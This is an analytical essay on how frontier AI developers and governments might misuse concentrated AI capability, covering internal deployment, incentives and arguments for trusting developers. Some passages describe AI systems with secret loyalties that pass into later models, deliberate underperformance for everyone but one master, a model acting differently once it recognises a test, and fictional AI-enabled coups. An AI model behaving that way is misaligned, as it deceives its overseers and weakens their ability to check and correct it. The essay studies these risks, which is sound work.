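# How competition, secrecy and weak oversight can lead to misuse of concentrated AI capability

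## Who controls the strongest AI models, and what misusing them means

Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best resourced are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, and a handful of Chinese firms compete with them. Each company decides who may use its models and on what terms, and can use a model itself before anyone outside can.

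Misuse by controllers is harmful or illegitimate use of AI by the people or bodies that control it, namely its developers, their staff, and governments with privileged access. Much of the debate about AI misuse concerns outsiders instead, such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with malware. How much damage controllers could do depends largely on how much more capable their AI is than everyone else's. AI capability is concentrated when a few people or organisations can use it and others cannot match it.

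### Why so few companies

Cost is the most obvious reason. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. An older Epoch AI breakdown of the cost of developing a frontier model attributed 47–67% to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only a few per cent to energy.

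The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A newcomer therefore has to fund years of trial and error as well as one large run, unless it can learn from the leader what worked. In that case it could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price, which gives the leader a commercial reason to keep its methods private.

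Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share may grow considerably within a few years. There is enough hardware for more competitors than now exist, but almost nobody else has the hardware, staff, know-how and money all at once.

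Nobody had to plan this concentration of power. Anthropic's chief executive has said that it happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that it made him somewhat uncomfortable (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

### Models that only their developer can use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every new model starts out inside its developer, if only for a few weeks of testing. Stix and colleagues expect that period to lengthen, and expect some systems never to be released. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A model that can do part of their work helps to build the next model, so the leading company can pull further ahead,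 and may prefer to cut back on releases rather than share the advantage. This is a forecast, and the report acknowledges how little outsiders know about what companies deploy internally.

Before release, developers normally train a model to decline harmful requests and put filters around it. A helpful-only model is a version without the training to refuse. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of an image generator that produces whatever picture the user asks for, with no refusals, watermarks or prompt filters. The people most likely to have a helpful-only model are the developer's own staff, although a model deployed internally can also be an ordinary one that refuses harmful requests.

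Mathematics provides some evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, because outsiders can check the results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, all from one unreleased model. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium public service, so enormous amounts of computing on each problem do not explain the results.

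On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and that Claude often "outpaced" him. Few outsiders expected the proof. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a set of seven famous prize questions, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that even one more of them would be solved by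 the end of the year.

Ten days later Anthropic published work on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, though only for keys far larger than anyone uses. An outside panel of cryptographers agreed that the attack is hopelessly impractical today; The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) cites the panel's estimate that it would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations. Anthropic showed drafts to some outside cryptographers and the US government before making the result public. If the attack had worked on keys in actual use,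 a private company would for a while have decided who knew about it.

These results show the minimum that unreleased models can do. They don't measure how far those models are ahead of public ones, because nobody reports having given a public model the same problems, and public models can do original mathematics too. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta said that mathematicians had solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through the ordinary chat window. A direct comparison came out by mistake in March 2026, when a misconfigured website exposed drafts of an Anthropic announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes the drafts as claiming "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, which belonged to the company's most powerful line until then. Draft publicity is weak evidence, but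 Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and called it a step change. In June it launched Mythos to vetted organisations only, as The Tech Portal notes. A developer can thus give selected outsiders access to a model that the public can't use.

### What counts as misuse by controllers

If a model is very good at breaking into computer networks, that same capability could lead to four kinds of problem. If a customer uses it to rob a bank, that is misuse by a customer. If the developer's engineers set up a security test badly and the model damages a hospital's real network, that is an accident. If the model copies itself to outside servers because it has acquired a goal that nobody gave it, the AI is pursuing its own aims. If the developer's managers have it read a rival's email, that is misuse by controllers.

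METR makes a similar distinction among the dangers of an unreleased model, separating theft by outsiders, misuse by employees and an AI with unintended goals. It says employees are a special problem because testing a model before its public release does nothing about earlier misuse inside the company. Yet in January 2025, when METR was writing, many developers' safety frameworks concentrated on that kind of testing. These frameworks are published policies on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

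Such a framework is an internal safeguard, a restraint that the developer sets and maintains itself. Other examples are a board, a rule about which staff may use a model, and training a model to refuse certain requests. Outside oversight is scrutiny or restraint by a body that the developer does not control, such as a regulator or a court. The developer can enforce its own safeguards against a customer, but someone who runs the company may be able to change the rule they are breaking.

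Many writers reserve "misuse" for the intentional use of AI to do harm, which excludes harm that nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) define it more widely as people using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case. The wider definition is better suited to the people who control the strongest models, because someone who runs an AI company can use a model to get around the people entitled to scrutinise a decision, break no law, and sincerely believe that the result is good for the world.

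Misuse by those who control the models also ranges from petty to catastrophic. The invented examples below are ordered from the least power gained to the most.

The least severe form of misuse is exploiting confidential data. Businesses put contracts, source code and unpublished research through AI systems. A developer could have an internal model search that material for signs of its competitors' plans. This would harm particular firms, which could sue if the practice became known.

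Evading regulators does wider damage because it weakens oversight of everything else a developer does. For example, a developer might ask its strongest model which records an inspector is likely to examine, and clean up only those.

Another form of misuse is covert influence over users or politics. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems advise the US government. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the official economic models predict collapse, and citizens who ask their personal AI advisers get persuasive arguments for the merger. Apex's systems have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. A smaller-scale example would be a popular chatbot that slants its answers about a bill to regulate its maker.

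The most serious misuse is seizing state power, for instance by turning a country's military AI systems against its government. AI could make this easier by removing the need for accomplices. 80,000 Hours observes that large undertakings have always needed many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), who had to be persuaded that the work was at least acceptable. An AI workforce needs no persuading if its controllers have trained it to comply. AI could also remove the need for accomplices in smaller misuses. For example, searching a million confidential documents used to take many staff, any of whom could have objected or gone to a journalist.

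Today's models and ordinary commercial motives would be enough for the two lowest steps. A coup by AI would require armed forces that rely on AI far more than they do now. Proof that companies cut corners with customers' data would therefore be weak evidence about whether any of them could or would take over a state.

### Harm that nobody meant

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that asking who intended a harm, or what malfunctioned, addresses only the last step in the chain of causes. They add a structural perspective by examining how a technology changes the situation people act in and how that situation shapes their use of it. They illustrate this with the claim, which historians still dispute, that railways helped to cause the First World War. In this account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so even leaders with defensive aims were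 under pressure to move early. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Replacing one engineer might have changed nothing, since the next would have faced the same rivals and the same boss. A cause is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk roughly the same. Structural pressure is a feature of the situation, such as rivalry or a lack of scrutiny, that pushes people with different motives towards the same conduct.

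The structural perspective is more useful for finding causes than for sorting harms. Most disasters mix bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives, and there is no good way to say which of them mainly caused a given disaster, so "structural" seems to add little as a third category beside accident and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the perspective as a complement to the other two. If pressure helped to produce the harm, ethics codes and punishment for the culprit will leave much of the risk in place, and someone has to change the incentives for everybody at once.

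When people say of misuse at an AI company that "nobody meant it", they can mean two different things. The weaker claim is that nobody intended misuse at the start. For example, a developer might fall behind a rival, and an executive might then have the internal model search customers' files, an idea that would have appalled the same executive a year earlier. The search is still deliberate misuse, and competitive pressure explains only how the executive came to intend it.

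The stronger claim is that there was no intent at any point. Suppose one team trains a chatbot to keep people coming back, another removes what it sincerely considers alarmism from the answers about AI regulation, and a manager cancels a review to meet a launch date. The chatbot now nudges millions of users towards the company's political interests, though nobody decided that it should. The Uber case is close to this, except that the engineers knowingly accepted a danger. It is also an imperfect example of misuse by controllers, because the crash benefited nobody. Misuse usually gives the controllers something they want, so it is harder to believe that none of them noticed.

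If someone eventually forms the intention to misuse a model, conscience, a colleague's objection or the fear of prosecution might still stop them. If nobody ever does, good values offer less protection because each person's own part looks acceptable, so somebody has to be in a position to see what the parts add up to. The stronger claim, that misuse can happen without anyone ever intending it, is much more plausible for slanted answers than for a coup, which is hard to imagine without someone giving the order. Even in the slow Apex story, the executives end up steering the government towards their own vision.

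## The argument that incentives can produce misuse nobody planned

People who expect AI companies to misuse their models argue that ordinary commercial pressure can lead a company, through a series of decisions that each look reasonable, to a point where misuse is easy and hardly anyone could stop it. This argument doesn't require thinking badly of the people who run these companies, since someone who would never have schemed to get unchecked power might still use it if they had it.

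### From rivalry to opportunity

In its strongest form the argument has six steps, each of which needs a premise that could turn out to be false.

1. Rivalry rewards internal use. A model that can do researchers' work is worth most to a company while its rivals have nothing as good. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes such advantages as too valuable to forgo, and not only in research: a company could also have its best model study users' emotional responses and social connections to make a product more engaging. The premise is that the model earns more inside the company than customers would pay for it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and heard both sides. In ten interviews the shortage of computing power came up as a reason to keep such models for internal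 work, and in ten the need for revenue and investors came up as a reason to release them. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

2. Advantage rewards secrecy. Competitors can learn from a model they are able to use, for instance by training a cheaper one on its answers. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to keep models with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves, and 12 interviews mentioned competitive advantage as a reason. (Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so this is better evidence of how insiders reason than of what will happen.) The premise is that secrets keep, yet staff change employers and rivals make the same discoveries. So far the delays have lasted months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026),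 Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026 and gave it to a few cybersecurity partners in April.

3. Automation removes staff whose consent was needed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that the need for willing helpers limits how extreme a project can be. A company that replaces its engineers to save money loses that limit without having meant to. For this to matter, AI has to do the work well enough that a person's refusal stops nothing, and it has to refuse less often than the person did. How often it refuses depends on how the company trains it. A company could build an AI engineer that is harder to intimidate than a junior employee with a mortgage.

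4. Fewer outsiders can object. Regulators and journalists learn a good deal about companies from the people who work there, so a smaller staff means fewer leaks. Outsiders who have only a weaker model may also be unable to check what a stronger one has produced. The premise is that the company stays ahead and can keep its records closed. A competitor with an equally good model might spot a suspicious result, and a law could open the records whether or not anyone inside complains.

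5. Each small step looks justified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, draw from his account the point that a company can see the danger of going too fast and still decide that it can't slow down, because a competitor won't. (Formal models of races put this reasoning into mathematics.) A manager can defend a shortened review or a wider access right in the same way. The premise is that people compare each decision with falling behind and that nobody has to answer for the total. A board that had to approve all the changes together might well refuse.

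6. An opportunity appears that nobody sought. The head of the company now has a very capable workforce that doesn't argue, and few people are watching. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. The premise here is about human nature: some people who would never have worked towards such a position would exploit it. Others would not, out of conscience, fear of getting caught, or doubt about whether the AI would really stay on their side.

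The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Companies already use their best models before anyone else can, so the claims about internal use and secrecy involve little speculation. The disappearance of staff who could refuse is a forecast, and it matters most for the largest abuses. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed as it was then. Petty misuse doesn't require most of these steps, only today's models and a few willing helpers.

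### What could replace human accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state. The AI they have in mind outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They identify three risk factors, which differ in how much planning they require.

An AI workforce loyal to the leader of an institution would carry out orders that soldiers or officials might refuse. A head of state can openly argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and a chief executive can openly ask for AI staff that do as they are told. Forethought notes that leaders have reasons to want obedient systems apart from any thought of seizing power, since obedience helps with whatever else they are trying to do. An alternative is also hard to specify, because laws, instructions, professional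 norms and morality conflict. Many people would also be nervous about an AI that decides for itself when an order is illegitimate.

Unlike misuse that nobody planned, a secret loyalty has to be put into an AI system on purpose. Once a chief executive had one generation of AI systems with a secret loyalty, those systems could build it into the next generation, and so on until a version reached the government or the army. Forethought judged in 2025 that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. Automated research would remove the need for those people. Audits might still find the loyalty, and a conspirator would also have to worry about tests that nobody has invented yet. On episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson imagined someone discovering a new test five years later and running it on a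 stored copy of the old model.

The remaining risk factor, exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup, could arise without any bad intention. Rising costs may reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Managers at a company might sensibly restrict access to a model because it is good at designing weapons. The chief executive may then ask for an exemption, citing productivity or legal liability, and few employees could refuse. If AI also takes over the research, the human researchers no longer need access. A handful of people could then have capabilities that nobody else has or even knows about. One proposed remedy is to share access among several independent parties.

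The risk factors also reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce could insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, and exclusive access to the best AI would help hide it from auditors. A secretly loyal system could deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its real abilities. A company could therefore acquire obedient systems and restrict access to its best AI for ordinary business reasons, then later find that it had most of what a secret plot requires.

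### An engineer that follows every lawful order

One of Forethought's invented scenarios shows how unplanned misuse could start. A leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to respect ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that the limits would harm productivity.

The managers may be right about productivity. An AI engineer that stops to question its assignments is slower than one that doesn't, and a rival may be about to use the faster kind. When the managers make the decision, nobody is misusing the AI or planning to, but the decision changes what someone can later get done with it.

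Suppose that two years afterwards the chief executive wants the company's next model to secretly favour the company whenever it advises a government. If the engineers were human, several of them would have to prepare the training data, run the training and keep it secret, and any of them could refuse or go to the board. The AI engineer checks only whether the instruction is legal. If no law clearly forbids it, the system complies, and the next model has a secret loyalty that it can pass on to its successors.

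The person who gives this order need not be one of the managers who rejected the limits. It could be a successor, or an official after a government takeover. The managers' decision made the order possible, and their good intentions do not constrain whoever gives it. The managers also gave up a protection that nobody had designed, which was the reluctance of senior engineers to do something disgraceful. Because that reluctance was not a company policy or a budget item, its loss would not have appeared in the comparison of costs and benefits.

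The example's productivity argument works against broad ethical judgement, which might lead the system to refuse many kinds of ordinary work, but it hardly works against a narrow ban on inserting hidden loyalties, which an honest engineer would almost never run into. Forethought recommends a rule of that kind. A company under heavy competitive pressure could adopt it with little loss of productivity, so competition is a poor explanation if managers reject it. The law might also prohibit more than the scenario assumes. A government that bought a model with a hidden loyalty could have a good case for fraud, so a system that carefully followed the law might refuse to insert one.

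### Ambition and economics

Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. In her forum post about it, *New 80k problem profile*, she says that some people who worry about the subject mostly fear that somebody will deliberately seize power, while others fear that economic forces and incentives will give power to a few people who aren't seeking it.

In the economic version of the argument, governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and don't rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied most of the revenue, those reasons would weaken. As 80,000 Hours describes, elections could continue while governments catered mainly to the companies, and nobody would have had to conspire. This would concentrate power, but misuse would begin only when the people who benefited used their AI in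 harmful or illegitimate ways, for example by slanting the advice it gives to voters.

Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, suggested that scenarios with deliberate bad actors seem more worrying than purely structural ones. Hadshar, one of the main writers on unplanned concentration, was unsure how sharp the distinction is but said she would agree if she had to choose. She added that we will probably get a world of powerful people acting strategically. It therefore seems more likely that economic pressure will create an opening and an ambitious person will use it.

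Almost everybody stands to lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful today, so there is strong reason to expect resistance. Hadshar replies that people may fail to coordinate. Events could move faster than institutions, wars or unemployment could take up everyone's attention, and the change could be hard to tell from normal corruption while it is happening. Some of those who might have resisted would also be getting very rich. These reasons explain why resistance could fail, but not how often it would.

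### How rare lapses add up

Even people who resist nearly every temptation may give in occasionally. Suppose five frontier developers each face four decisions a year in which misuse is both tempting and feasible, such as whether to search a customer's files for a rival's plans or slant a report to a regulator. If the chance of misuse at each of these 20 decisions is 2% and the decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 go well is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one case of misuse in a year is about 33%. In general, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of misuse at each decision and *n* is the number of decisions.

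All these inputs are invented, but varying them shows what matters:

| Chance of misuse at each decision | Decisions a year | Chance of at least one case in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 33% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 0.5% at four developers, 8% at the fifth | 20 | 34% |
| 1% in nine years out of ten, 11% in the tenth | 20 | 25% on average |

Good values lower the chance of misuse at each decision, and halving that chance brings the yearly figure down to 18%. Structure affects how many such decisions arise, and more confidential data, more secret projects and fewer colleagues to consult all add to the number. If the number doubles, the yearly figure for the more scrupulous developers returns to 33%. The two effects overlap somewhat, since pressure can also make people more likely to give in at each decision.

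One careless company can also account for most of the risk. If four developers are very careful and the fifth is not, the average rate can still be 2%. But even if the four careful companies never misused AI, the yearly chance of misuse would fall only from 34% to 28%.

The assumption of independence is the least realistic part. A war scare or a rival's breakthrough would tempt all five companies at once. In the last row of the table, the average rate is again 2%, but the lapses cluster. Most years are safer than in the original example, but in the bad year the chance of at least one case is 90%, with about two cases expected. If all 20 decisions always went the same way, the chance of any misuse in a given year would be only 2%, but any misuse would involve all 20. Arrangements for companies to monitor one another would be weakest in the years when lapses cluster.

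### Whether misuse is likely

Nobody has measured the 2%, and critics can fairly say that an invented number doesn't justify the word "likely". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe, and that an argument has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The six steps offer an explanation, but all of them have to happen. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance. For the sequence to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of about 89%.

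Experts take the general danger seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, and each rated only risks in their own field. Centralisation of power came fourth, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it, including competition between developers, all scored 3.49, so the ranking among them means very little.

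The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power by 2030 at 18% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and at 11% if they take practical, affordable precautions. Catastrophic here means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something comparable such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. For competition between developers, the estimates were 17% without those precautions and 7% with them. The experts apparently think the risk from competition is easier to reduce than the risk from centralised power. When everyone could pick three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

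These figures support the argument less than they appear to. The category covers growing inequality and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as power, so an expert who worried only about wages could have given it a high score. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The study shows that many informed people consider concentrated power dangerous, but it didn't measure how likely they think developers are to misuse their own models.

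Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thinks it quite likely that the heads of AI companies will use their models to gain a bit more influence, and he accuses Elon Musk of already doing so by altering the prompts of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to promote political views that Musk likes. He is much less sure that an executive would take an egregious step such as ordering a secret loyalty, or that it would work. If each of those had a 40% chance, the combined chance would be 16%, which he treats as roughly consistent with his 10% estimate. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president could attempt a coup as well as a company.

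A more detailed estimate from November 2026 suggests that companies are less dangerous than governments. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government would probably notice a company on its territory growing dangerously strong and could intervene. Most of the 23% involves a head of government, sometimes together with a leading AI company.

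Both estimates are mostly informed guesswork, and neither makes a takeover more likely than not. Calling pettier kinds of misuse "likely" is defensible, because opportunities are frequent, present-day models are good enough and nobody has to overcome an army. For a coup, the argument shows at most that the chance is too high to ignore. That may be enough, since people would not accept a 10% risk of losing their democracy in any other field.

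### Intent at the moment of acting

A different objection is that even if all this about pressure is true, individuals are still responsible for misuse. Somebody has to give the instruction to search a customer's files, and that person could have declined, as other people under the same pressure do. If so, the remedy is to put decent people in charge and punish those who give such instructions.

Serious misuse usually does require someone to intend it, but the argument from incentives can accept this, because the intention may form only after that person has gained power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run a single national AI project. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later he comes to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise the technology, and on the advice of an AI that nobody else can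 consult, he has all future systems made secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves intends the coup, but an interview on the day of his appointment might have shown only a conscientious man, because he formed the intention after he gained power and partly because he had it.

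Punishment has a similar limit. It deters people who expect somebody to find out and to be strong enough to act, and the earlier steps make both discovery and enforcement less likely. Even so, the objection is useful, because if a person has to give an order, a colleague or an AI system could refuse to carry it out.

When a chatbot comes to favour its maker without anyone intending it, employees never receive an order they could refuse. If an employee reports the bias and managers decide to leave it because it is good for business, the company is then misusing the model deliberately.

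## The argument for relying on developers' values and safeguards

People who would rely on developers start from the premise that the values of those in charge affect how problems with AI are handled. For example, whether a manager corrects a company chatbot after learning that it slants its answers depends partly on what the manager cares about. These people think the leaders of the best AI companies take the dangers seriously, understand them better than outsiders do, and have practical reasons to behave well.

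Almost no one at these companies asks for trust alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both want some outside rules. They developed most of their arguments in response to other dangers, mainly customers who want weapons and AI systems that escape control. Some of these arguments are weaker when the danger is the developer itself.

### A careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If such models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to have one to prove it. By this argument, a cautious organisation that stays far behind the frontier can't do the research that matters most.

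The argument also depends on what would happen if the careful organisation stayed out. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On that assumption, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety, in a passage quoted by Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*.

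In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". He argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone, and has much more influence if it is at the frontier. One of his examples is Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from general release for about four months, which gave many companies time to secure their systems. A careless company might have sold the model to everyone at once. Amodei thinks Anthropic had a lead of several months and gave up a good part of it by waiting.

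During those four months, Anthropic had a model that was very good at finding ways into computer networks, and it alone decided who else could use it. Holding a model back protects the public from criminals, but it also concentrates capability. For anyone worried about misuse by those who control the model, the delay is reassuring only if the company can be trusted.

How much a careful developer reduces the risk depends on its effect on the others. Take the invented figures used earlier, with five developers that each face four tempting decisions a year and misuse AI in 2% of them, and add a careful company that does so in only 0.5%:

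| Situation | Chance of at least one case in a year |
|---|---|
| Five developers, no careful newcomer | 33% |
| The careful company joins as a sixth | 35% |
| The careful company takes the place of one of the five | 29% |
| It joins as a sixth, and its example brings the others down to 1.5% | 28% |

A careful company that joins the leading AI developers reduces the risk of misuse only if it displaces a worse one or improves the others' conduct. Otherwise it slightly increases the risk, because one more company could lapse. Other leading companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one in 2023, possibly because of its influence, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators on all of them could explain the resemblance just as well.

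The word "nearly" in Amodei's premise also matters more than it used to. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and began releasing it when the gap to the best public models had narrowed. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier at all. According to Amodei, Anthropic was several months ahead in early 2026. Leading by several months is a different risk from following close behind, because the leader may be bringing dangerous capabilities forward by about that much.

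OpenAI argues instead for sharing capability widely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a handful of companies will hold the power that comes with superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the second. The company aims to put general AI in as many hands as possible and wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions, which should be "not just made by AI labs". Altman adds that no lab can ensure a good future alone. OpenAI is therefore asking the public to trust it to share its capability, more than to hold that capability well. However, the promise mostly concerns products. When OpenAI published its mathematical results in October, nobody outside the company could use the model that had produced them.

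### What developers know that regulators don't

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives two general reasons for doubting regulators. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated economic trade-offs. The second, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

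Outside inspectors know less about an AI model than its developer does, partly because they have less access to it. During some of Anthropic's tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers also altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would take the situation for real, and it then behaved worse. An inspector who saw only the ordinary test results would have been too confident in the model. To discover this, the inspector would have needed access to the model's internals and people who knew how to manipulate them.

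Amodei adds that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. He is talking about predictions that AI will inevitably seek power, but the six-step argument from incentives to misuse also sounds clean and deserves some of the same suspicion. However, that argument is about how companies behave under pressure. Building models gives nobody special insight into that, and an antitrust lawyer may well know more about it than an AI developer.

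The argument that developers know their models best is strong when applied to what a model can do, but weak when applied to how the developer uses it. The company is best placed to know whether a manager has had a model read customers' files, but it is also the suspect. Regulators' ignorance can be a reason to demand information as well as a reason to stand aside. Tax inspectors know less about a firm's accounts than the firm does, so governments require the firm to hand them over. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2025, when it backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents.

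### Rules written too early

Amodei writes that a fixed list of safety requirements for future models will very likely put 95% of the compliance effort into requirements that hardly matter, while omitting some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has found this repeatedly with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When that happens, a company can amend its framework much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

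OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, sees the same mistake in current bills. Legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companions to remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Nobody knows whether this works, and users may learn to ignore warnings that matter. Frazier also fears that high compliance costs will favour the leading companies, which would concentrate power further.

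These examples all concern rules that depend on a forecast of what AI will do or how people will react to it. Some rules against misuse by those who control AI don't need such a forecast. A ban on searching customers' files for a rival's plans, or on building a secret loyalty into a model, will make as much sense in five years as it does now, whatever models can do by then.

The same flexibility that lets a company drop a pointless rule also lets it drop an inconvenient one. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause on its own, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition may be a good reason to drop the pledge, but it is a different reason from discovering that the pledge had targeted the wrong risk.

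By June, Amodei himself thought the time for waiting was over. He wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Anyone who still argues that it is too early for such rules has to disagree with him about the evidence.

### Whether restraint pays

Even a developer with ordinary motives might behave well if customers, staff and investors reward it for doing so. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing presents the company's mission as a competitive advantage that helps it attract talented people, according to newmoney's Greek report *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Safety research can also make a model more useful to paying customers. Large customers have leverage because they supply so much revenue. Five of them supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company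 would lose a noticeable amount if one left after learning that Anthropic had gone through that customer's confidential data.

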